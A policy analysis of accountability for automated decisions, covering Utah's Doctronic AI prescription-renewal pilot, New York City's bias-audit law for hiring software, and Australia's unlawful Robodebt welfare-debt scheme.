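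The AI may become less cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one the doctors reviewed.

The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could exploit deliberately, though the Office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. The Office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because most measurements of benefits come in later phases.

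### What a clean run can show

Suppose doctors review 250 independent renewals and find no serious error. If the AI makes a serious error in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance of 250 clean cases is (1 − *p*)^250, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. The result therefore rules out error rates above about 1.2% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. For more than about 30 cases, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives a good estimate of this limit.

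| Cases with no serious error | Highest error rate still possible at 95% confidence | Serious errors per 100,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two together) | 0.24% | 240 |

A single serious error among the 1,000 cases would raise the upper limit on the rate of serious errors from 0.3% to about 0.47%, though the true rate could be far lower. To find out whether the AI is safer than the usual process, the state would also need to know how often doctors make serious errors when renewing prescriptions, but the agreement doesn't require a comparison group.

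Real reviews are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. Doctronic says many patients return almost immediately for a second or third drug, and renewals based on the same incomplete medical history are not independent tests. The total may also include only a few cases from a dangerous group of drugs. If only ten of the 250 patients took blood thinners, an error rate as high as 26% for those drugs would still be possible after ten clean reviews. The confusion over medication classes matters because 250 reviews in each class would have been a much stronger test. Reviewers can also miss errors. If they notice only half of the serious ones, the limit for 250 cases doubles to 2.4%.

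Sampling in phase three would be slow to reveal a problem. Suppose Doctronic handles 2,000 renewals a month, 0.3% of them contain a serious error, and doctors check 5%. Six patients a month would get a renewal with a serious error, but the chance that the month's sample of 100 includes even one of them is about 26%. Over a year, the samples would very probably include at least one, but about 72 patients would have received such a renewal. The state can use sampling to detect whether the system is getting worse, but it would do little to protect any particular patient.

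### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it went live. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

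The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the pilot before launch and that the Board's role was advisory. They mainly argued that the program already met the standard of care because a licensed doctor was reviewing every refill. This reasonably addressed the risk in April, but it was a poor answer to doctors worried about autonomous prescribing, because the review of every refill would end with phase one.

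The critics got some changes. In the May memorandum, the Office proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, and adding screening questions and regular doctor's visits for patients on certain blood thinners. It also recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or accept a free video appointment, but did not require either. The Office defended keeping these steps optional partly by arguing that the list already excluded the drugs for which a full record matters most. Yet it also wanted current laboratory results on file for some drugs that were on the list, namely certain blood thinners and chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The Board's point about reassessment seems right for at least these drugs.

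*Healthcare AI* lists changes to the pilot, including the removal of one drug and outside validation of Doctronic's data. According to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026), one member complained at the June meeting that the discussion had started with "how do we do this" rather than "should we do this". The Office and the Board have since set up a joint working group.

### Who answers for a wrong renewal

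If the AI renewed a blood thinner for a patient who had begun to bleed internally, and the patient ended up in hospital, they could sue Doctronic, because the agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact. But in May the Office found that Doctronic claimed in its terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, six months of fees would exceed $200 only if the patient had more than 50 renewals in that time.

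The Office objected that Doctronic was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. The slides for the Board later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability".

The doctor named on the prescription is harder to hold to account. The Division of Professional Licensing has agreed not to discipline a Doctronic provider merely for being the named prescriber, if that provider relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who reviewed a case carelessly in phase one may fall outside this protection, because they did more than appear as the prescriber. In phase three, most prescriptions could name a doctor who never saw the case and whom the division has agreed not to discipline for being named. The agreement doesn't stop the patient from suing.

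Doctronic must also cover claims against the Office and the Division that arise from its work under the agreement. The company is therefore the main actor, and the Office is the main forum it answers to. The Office receives monthly reports, can demand more information and can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which would expose Doctronic to the normal rules on unlicensed practice. Patients can complain to the Office, but the agreement exempts Doctronic from a telehealth rule that would have required it to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. A patient who wanted to prove that the AI never asked about bleeding might therefore have to go to court to get the logs.

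### Still in phase one

About seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. Perrone (2026) reported in the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the company expected in July to move soon to fully automated refills. The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The agreement's first 12 months ended in October. It allows one extension of up to a year, but the state does not appear to have announced whether it granted one.

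The state has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, and in October it announced partnerships with outside evaluators for its clinical pilots. No findings appear to be public yet, but Utah is already expanding the approach. It approved three more pilots in October, and Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that these could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review.

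Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft law on clinical AI that the Office published on 24 November for the 2027 legislative session. Under the draft, review counts as meaningful only if a licensed clinician has checked the AI's output for that patient before the patient receives it. Doctronic's first phase could meet that test, but checking prescriptions after patients have them could not, even if doctors checked every one. The draft would also make the company liable as a healthcare provider, with no protection from malpractice claims.

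## New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City employers that use certain hiring software must have it independently audited for bias every year and publish the results. An audit can find patterns across thousands of applicants that a recruiter reading one application at a time would probably miss. Similarly, a doctor cannot work out a sepsis model's error rate from single alerts.

New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) requires bias audits of hiring software, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

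### What the employer must do

Suppose a retailer in Manhattan wants to use software that scores CVs. It may do so only if an independent auditor has tested the software within the past year. The retailer must post a summary of the results on its website, along with the date it began using the software. It must also tell candidates who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the software on them, that it will use it and which qualifications and characteristics the software assesses.

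The law also lets candidates request a different selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, nevertheless calls this a right to "opt out". The law also does not require employers to explain their decisions to rejected candidates, whereas American lenders must give refused applicants their main reasons.

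The auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the software, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But DCWP does not approve auditors, so the employer or the vendor can choose its own. Employers that break the law face penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. Wright and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year.

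### The impact ratio

The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 500 men and 400 women apply to a retailer, and the software selects 200 of the men and 120 of the women for interviews, the selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, so the women's impact ratio is 0.75.

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
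|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

Women were therefore three-quarters as likely as men to get an interview. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method disadvantages a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and does not settle whether an employer has discriminated unlawfully. The software would have had to select 128 women to reach 0.8.

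Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The retailer could publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the software. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, confirms that the law requires no specific action based on the audit's results. Other laws still prohibit discrimination, but DCWP does not enforce them and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

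Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The combinations can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the broader groups. In one of DCWP's invented examples, the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole but 0.33 for Asian women.

Ratios for very small groups are unreliable. In another of DCWP's examples, the software selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would raise it to 0.90. Auditors may therefore leave a group out of the ratio calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data. The statistical reason is sound, but the same small groups may be left out every year. Wright and colleagues found that audits omitted 20% of impact ratios on these grounds, mostly for Indigenous groups.

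### What the audit leaves out

A retailer could meet every requirement and still know little about whether its software is fair or useful.

| What the required audit does not cover | What it could miss |
|---|---|
| Age and disability | Software that marks down older applicants or people with gaps in their work history |
| Job performance | Software that chooses applicants almost at random, which would tend to produce good ratios |
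| The employer's actual cut-off score | A large gap among the few applicants who score high enough for an interview |
| The employer's results on their own | Bias at one employer, if the audit combines data from many |
| People who have not applied | Software that decides whom to invite to apply |
| Recruiters' later decisions | Bias in choosing among the people whom the software recommends |

Unlike a bank's validation of a credit model, the New York audit does not have to check whether applicants with high scores became good employees.

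When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants. This comparison can miss disparities at the cut-off an employer actually uses. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to a retailer, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the retailer interviews only the top 100, and 65 of them are men, the interview rates are 13% for men and 7% for women. The impact ratio for interviews is then 0.54, and the auditor need not report it.

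Combining employers' data can hide just as much. An employer may rely on an audit that uses several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the software. Suppose the retailer selects 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.5. Other employers that use the same software select 360 of 900 men and 360 of 900 women. The combined ratio is 0.95, and the retailer can publish that figure as its audit result.

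Many applicants also do not state their sex or race, and auditors are not allowed to guess them. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this could matter by calculating the ratio under extreme assumptions. Suppose another 100 people applied to the first retailer without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the software rejected them all, the women's selection rate would fall from 30% to 24%, and the ratio would be 0.60. If it selected them all, the rate would be 44% and the ratio 1.10, meaning women were selected more often than men. The published ratio of 0.75 could therefore be much too high or much too low, although the missing applicants would almost certainly include both men and women.

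### How an employer can fall outside the law

Local Law 144 covers software that "substantially assists or replaces" a person's discretion. DCWP's rule limits this to three situations: the employer relies only on the software's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way.

The law applies if the retailer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and experience and a written test 30% each, but not if all three count equally. The software could be identical in both cases and reject the same people. Wright and colleagues point out that a candidate could encounter the same product at two employers and have the protection of an audit at only one.

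New York City's law, like the American exemption for medical software, treats human judgement as a reason for less outside scrutiny but doesn't require anyone to measure how well people exercise it. A recruiter prone to automation bias might follow the score almost every time, even if company policy gives it only a third of the weight. The law arguably should apply to that recruiter's employer, but an outsider would have no way of knowing how closely the recruiter follows the score.

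Each employer decides whether the law covers its software, and it does not have to tell DCWP or the public if it decides that the law does not apply. A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer has broken the law, has concluded that its software is exempt, or uses no such software. Nobody outside the company can tell which explanation is right, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

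### What researchers found

To see what a job seeker would find, Wright and colleagues asked 155 students at Cornell University to search for audits and notices in October and November 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The 267 employers with jobs open in the city at the time accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices.

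Nobody knows how many of the employers used covered software, so these low numbers do not show that 95% of them broke the law. The researchers also drew most of the sample from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops, restaurants or warehouses. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York.

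Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, and perhaps most, tools on the market violate the rule. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, although it may simply have stopped using the software. This evidence is consistent with employers publishing mainly favourable audits, but does not prove that they do.

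Gerchick and colleagues later collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits, since a report can cover several tools or jobs. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier count, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios and a single low one puts it in the 53%. None of the low ratios came from comparisons by sex alone.

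The quality of the audits was often poor:

- In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and several audits lacked this information for most applicants.
- In 86%, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the software, which the law requires employers to publish.
- In 54%, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor follows the city's formula.

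About 16% of the reports used test data instead of results from real applicants. The city allows this when there is too little real data, but it sets no standards for test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores normally favour no group, so such an audit would probably make the software look fair however biased it was.

Gerchick and colleagues think the reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted on tools from the vendor HireVue probably include results from the same underlying analyses. The rules allow employers to share data this way, but a candidate reading JetBlue's report would struggle to tell how much of it was about JetBlue.

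The missing data also makes the reassuring results less reliable. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed that all applicants with missing information belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, the usual threshold. Under the more realistic assumption that those applicants had the same mix of sex and race as everyone else, 28% could have been below it.

### One violation or seventeen

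In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review and called DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper. These concerned audit quality, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

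The 17 are potential violations, and one company could account for several. But the comparison probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies had published an audit, so neither DCWP nor the Comptroller could use this sample to find employers that had failed to publish a required one.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, and its system for receiving them worked badly. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells audits of hiring software and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

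Candidates seldom know whether an employer uses covered software, so even a perfect helpline would receive few complaints about missing audits. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave DCWP no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had this power and rarely used it.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to fix its handling of complaints, track whether employers renew their audits each year, consult the city's technology office and ask companies to demonstrate their software. It declined to investigate why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. DCWP said it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because an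 agency that waits for complaints is unlikely to find such evidence.

In January 2026 DLA Piper told employers they might face more frequent investigations and higher penalties. The New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) has since required a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

### The vendor in court

Local Law 144 makes the employer responsible for the audit, although the vendor usually trains and maintains the software. The employer may therefore have to ask the vendor for data that neither the employer nor its auditor can get any other way. The EU AI Act, by contrast, will require providers of CV-screening software to test it before selling it.

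A federal lawsuit in California, *Mobley v. Workday*, could make vendors more accountable. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's recruitment software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after employers using its platform rejected him for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes.

On 22 June 2026, Judge Rita Lin refused to dismiss most of the claims Workday had challenged. Sellers (2026) reports in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* that she ruled Workday could face liability under California law even when both the applicant and the job are outside the state, because it allegedly directed the screening from its California headquarters. She also let the plaintiffs pursue a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment, to flag applicants. Workday denies wrongdoing and says its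 technology considers only job qualifications. That would not fully answer the claim, because an employment gap can seem relevant to qualifications and still disadvantage people who have been ill.

The current dispute is about whether applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people to join the age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which the company describes itself as a vendor that "made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday argues that:

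- each employer chose which features to switch on and whom to reject, so the court would have to examine the company's role job by job;
- for most of the people who joined the age claim, there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored or ranked them;
- applicants describe the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

A weakness of the last argument is that most job applications fail with or without AI, so similar rejections cannot show whether the software lowered anyone's chances. Testing this would require comparing selection rates for similar applicants with and without the software. Workday's first argument is stronger, because employers can configure the same feature in very different ways. It also illustrates the problem of many hands, since the vendor points to the employer's decision, while the employer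 may avoid Local Law 144 by saying that the score was only one factor.

Better records could settle some of these questions. A log of which applications the software had scored would show who belonged in the case. The data that the plaintiffs obtained from Workday does not include applicants' ages, so their expert did not analyse age. A New York bias audit would not have helped, because it does not cover age either.

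The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. A ruling for Workday would not settle whether its software discriminates, and individual applicants could still try to prove their own claims. The case also matters to employers, because lawyers and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission say that employers are responsible for bias in the tools they buy.

### Does publication help when enforcement is weak?

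Supporters of a law like this can argue that it does not need many fines, because candidates can read the audits and avoid biased employers. The risk of bad publicity or a lawsuit should also push employers towards fairer software, which would give vendors a commercial reason to improve their products.

There is little sign that candidates benefit in this way. The students in Wright and colleagues' study had training and knew what they were looking for, but often failed to find an audit or a notice after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. None of the 13 distinct reports contained enough information to help someone decide whether to apply. A candidate who found a ratio of 0.75 would have few options, because the employer does not have to offer another selection process. The candidate also could not tell whether a company with human recruiters would be fairer, since such companies do not have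 to publish any ratios.

Employers probably feel some pressure, but it may not lead them to improve their software. A low published ratio could be used as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost far more than the city's penalties. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise an employer to keep a bad audit private, or to give the score slightly less weight so that the law no longer applies. The company that stopped using its tools in New York shows that the law can change behaviour, but whether its applicants are better off depends on how fair its recruiters are.

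The defence is more convincing when the audience is researchers. The 32 companies that DCWP and the Comptroller examined came from lists of published audits compiled by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. Without publication, outsiders would not have discovered the random test scores or the impossible ratios, and the Comptroller would have had much less material for checking the city's work. These benefits did not depend on DCWP fining anyone, but they came only from employers that had chosen to publish.

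Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers file each audit with the enforcement agency, the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), before using the software, and that the agency keep all audits in a public archive. Researchers would then not have to search for the audits, and employers could not quietly replace old results. The archive would not reveal employers that had wrongly decided they were exempt. New York could address this by borrowing from the EU AI Act, which requires providers to document and register their reasons for claiming an exemption. An employer that uses scoring software but believes the law does not apply would have to state how much weight its recruiters give the score, and DCWP could compare that statement with their actual decisions.

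## Robodebt: automated welfare debts in Australia

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used automated calculations to reclaim welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. Beach (2026), the Federal Court judge who approved the latest compensation, called the scheme "a fiasco in public administration" in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

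The central step in Robodebt's software was to divide a person's yearly pay by 26. The software did not learn from data or predict anything, yet the scheme failed on accountability, transparency, auditability and human oversight. This suggests that these principles matter for all automated decisions, including those made without AI.

### How averaging created debts

Many Australian benefits depend on a person's earnings each fortnight. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits under the name Centrelink, had the fortnightly earnings that recipients reported, and the tax office had each person's pay for the whole year. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the department spread the yearly pay evenly across the year's fortnights and looked for fortnights in which this average was higher than the reported earnings. It then invited the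 person to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if they could not.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the second half and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. Averaging her pay over the year's 26 fortnights makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in each one. Assume for simplicity that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100.

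| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual pay | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged pay | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit she could have had on the averaged pay | Not relevant | A$100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$450 |

The department would demand 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, from someone who owed nothing.

Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explains in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to do so, and students especially, because the tax and academic years do not coincide. The Australian tax year starts in July, so a student who graduates in November and starts work in January receives student payments and a full-time wage in the same tax year.

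A large gap between the yearly pay in someone's tax data and the earnings they reported is still a good reason to ask for their payslips, but it does not prove that they owe anything.

### Fewer checks and a reversed burden of proof

Before Robodebt, staff investigated such gaps themselves and could ask employers for pay records. Under the new scheme, a computer selected the cases and the department sent letters telling people to confirm or correct their income online. If they did not respond, the system could use the averaged figure and raise a debt. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* reports the public inquiry's finding that debts based on wrong data "were issued with no review". The Law Society Journal's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings* reports that by the end of 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. Staff had previously handled about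 that many cases in a year.

Although the law required the department to establish that a debt existed, recipients had to prove that it did not, and some needed payslips from as far back as 2010. This was especially hard for people whose former employers had closed. The letters did not explain the basis of the debts, as UTS's *Reflections on Government Robodebt Royal Commission response* points out, so people could not easily tell whether a demand was wrong. Meanwhile, the department could take money from their benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts.

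Human review would not necessarily have fixed this. An official who checked the calculation in the woman's case would have found it correct, since A$26,000 divided by 26 is A$1,000. To protect her, the official would also have needed the time to obtain her payslips and the authority to cancel the debt.

### What officials knew

Human Services designed and ran the scheme, but another department, Social Services, was responsible for benefits policy. In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the government to consider what people actually earned each fortnight. Separate policy advice warned that the resulting debts could be wrong.

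In February 2015 Human Services briefed ministers that the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, agreed that officials should develop the plan and work on the necessary changes. But the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging. It stated that no new legislation was required and, falsely, that the government would assess income in the same way as before. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March. The government expected the wider package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure.

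The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry that could compel evidence, found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the legal warning had disappeared. Morrison has rejected the inquiry's criticisms of him. If Cabinet had seen the warning, the government would have had to drop averaging or ask Parliament to authorise it. Parliament might have agreed, but its members could at least have discussed cases like the woman's before anyone received a letter.

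### Why the scheme lasted so long

By the end of 2016 journalists and welfare groups were criticising averaging as inaccurate and possibly unlawful. The scheme continued for almost three more years, even though several bodies had the chance to stop it.

Recipients could ask the department for an internal review and then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could overturn a decision. Internal reviewers worked for the department whose method was in dispute. Beach notes that the tribunal rejected averaging in numerous decisions. However, each ruling covered only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish decisions from its first tier. The department could therefore accept defeat in one case and keep using the method in thousands of others. The department did not appeal to a higher tier, which could have produced a public ruling.

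The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began looking into Robodebt in early 2017. According to the Royal Commission, Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, did not tell the Ombudsman's staff about the 2014 legal advice when they met in January. The department later gave them that advice along with newer, more favourable advice. It also falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned an earlier version of the scheme, and withheld the instructions that would have disproved the claim.

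Both deception and the Ombudsman's own decisions contributed to the investigation's failure. Richard Glenn, the acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that he had doubted the department's legal advice and should have referred the matter to a tribunal (InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023)). A draft of his report raised questions about legality that the final version left out. The Royal Commission concluded that the report gave Robodebt "a veneer of legitimacy", according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. An incomplete investigation can therefore be worse than none, because ministers can cite it in reply to critics.

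Outside advisers also had little effect. In 2017 Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help with the scheme's operational problems, but never received a final report. In 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave Social Services draft advice that averaging was not a lawful basis for a debt, but the department did not ask the firm to finalise it. The Royal Commission later recommended that departments finalise draft advice within three months or record why they have not.

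Legal aid lawyers did not bring test cases to the Federal Court until 2019. When Madeleine Masterton sued, the department recalculated her debt as zero, which left the court with little to decide. A government can postpone a general ruling for a long time by cancelling the debt of anyone who sues. Deanna Amato brought a second case. After the Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law, the government conceded, and in November the court declared her debt invalid.

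### The money

| | People | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Debts unlawfully claimed | About 433,000 | At least A$1.763 billion |
| Money actually recovered | About 381,000 | About A$751 million |
| First settlement, 2021 | Group members who had repaid money | About A$112 million, including legal costs |
| Compensation under the 2025 settlement | About 125,000 registered claimants | A$475 million |
| Legal and administrative costs of the 2025 settlement | | Up to A$73.5 million |

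The government cancelled the unlawful debts and refunded what people had paid. The first settlement mainly gave them interest on that money, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The second compensates people for harm. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Attorney-General Michelle Rowland described it as the largest class action settlement in Australian history. The parties signed it in September 2025, and the court approved it on 23 June 2026.

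People who repaid unlawful debts can usually take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence. Others have to show that they suffered a loss, and most who do can take A$1,000. Claimants can instead ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Beach reports many documented deaths connected to Robodebts, and people who became mentally ill after losing someone close to them in this way can also claim. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and payments for individual assessments are expected to start in mid-2028. Some people will therefore wait more than ten years between the first letter and full compensation.

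The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. This is close to the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so much of it appears to be money the government had no right to claim.

### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but opened an investigation in April 2025. In March 2026 it found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, including Morrison.

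Neither Withnell nor Wilson is likely to face prosecution. The National Anti-Corruption Commission can make findings on the balance of probabilities, but a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt, without key admissions from the investigation. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* describes a trade-off in which investigators can force witnesses to answer questions, but prosecutors cannot use those answers against them. The public learned more about what happened, but the two officials may face few consequences beyond damage to their reputations.

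In 2024, a separate inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the public service's code of conduct. Some had already left the service and could not be given ordinary workplace penalties.

### What has changed in the law

The Australian Government accepted all 56 of the Royal Commission's numbered recommendations, fully or in principle. One would require officials who circulate a proposal to Cabinet ministers to attach any legal advice on whether it needs legislation. Others would legally require departments to help the Ombudsman, and require significant first-tier tribunal decisions on social security to be published. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' responses to the Ombudsman are now in force.

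Progress on automated decisions has been slower. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review and published algorithms that independent experts could examine. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. *No more Robodebt*, by the journalist Caitlin Wright (2026), reported in September that Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, had introduced a bill to implement both proposals and told parliament that the government had implemented neither.

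Chaney's main example was a tool that decides how much home support older Australians receive. She said staff could not override its results even when they believed them to be wrong. The tool may be far more accurate than Robodebt was, but when an applicant and their assessor agree that a result is wrong, an official still needs the power to change it.

Terry Carney, a legal scholar, ruled against averaging as a tribunal member in 2017. He argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better and may help against wider harms, but do little about the structural causes.

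### What the principles require of a state

A company can generally use any method that the law does not forbid, but a public agency needs legal authority for what it does to people, even when its decisions are accurate. Some Robodebt recipients had been overpaid, and when the department recalculated their debts properly, they owed at least as much as it had already recovered. The 2025 settlement still lets them claim compensation if the original demand caused them loss, because the government had no lawful basis for making it.

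The duty to give reasons is also broader here than for a lender, which must tell a refused applicant the main factors in its decision. An agency that demands money should show its calculation and the legal power it relies on. If the department had told the woman in one line that it assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, she could probably have spotted the mistake. Unlike a bank customer, she could not switch to another provider.

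She would also need an appeal she could use without a lawyer. But the Robodebt appeals show that correcting individual cases is not enough when the same rule produces all the errors. In Bovens's terms, the tribunal was a forum that could judge and impose consequences, but only for one decision at a time. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that the agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal issues and report them to senior officials.

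A public inquiry can examine the whole scheme. The Royal Commission published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had not seen when they settled in 2021. The claimants used these documents to challenge that settlement and to support a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. The government then agreed to pay another A$475 million. However, the inquiry began only in August 2022, after a change of government, and nobody harmed by Robodebt could have forced ministers to set it up.

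### Would newer rules have caught the fault?

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard dates from 2021 and became mandatory for central government departments in 2024. It requires them to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or interact with the public directly. Each record identifies who is responsible for the tool and describes its purpose, its data, its role in the decision, any human review and how people can appeal.

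If the department had published an honest record of Robodebt in 2015, a welfare lawyer might have read that it compared fortnightly reports with averaged yearly pay and seen the legal problem within minutes. But departments write their own records, and the officials who left averaging out of a Cabinet proposal could have left it out of a public record too. Departments can also withhold details that might help people commit fraud, and ministers presented Robodebt partly as a crackdown on welfare cheats. The standard is aimed at AI, statistical models and complex algorithms, so a department might also argue that it doesn't cover a calculation as simple as dividing yearly pay by 26.

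Registers that rely on agencies to report their own tools also tend to have gaps. About a year after the British standard became mandatory, its public register contained only 33 records. The state comptroller found in 2026 that New York City still had no complete list of its agencies' AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

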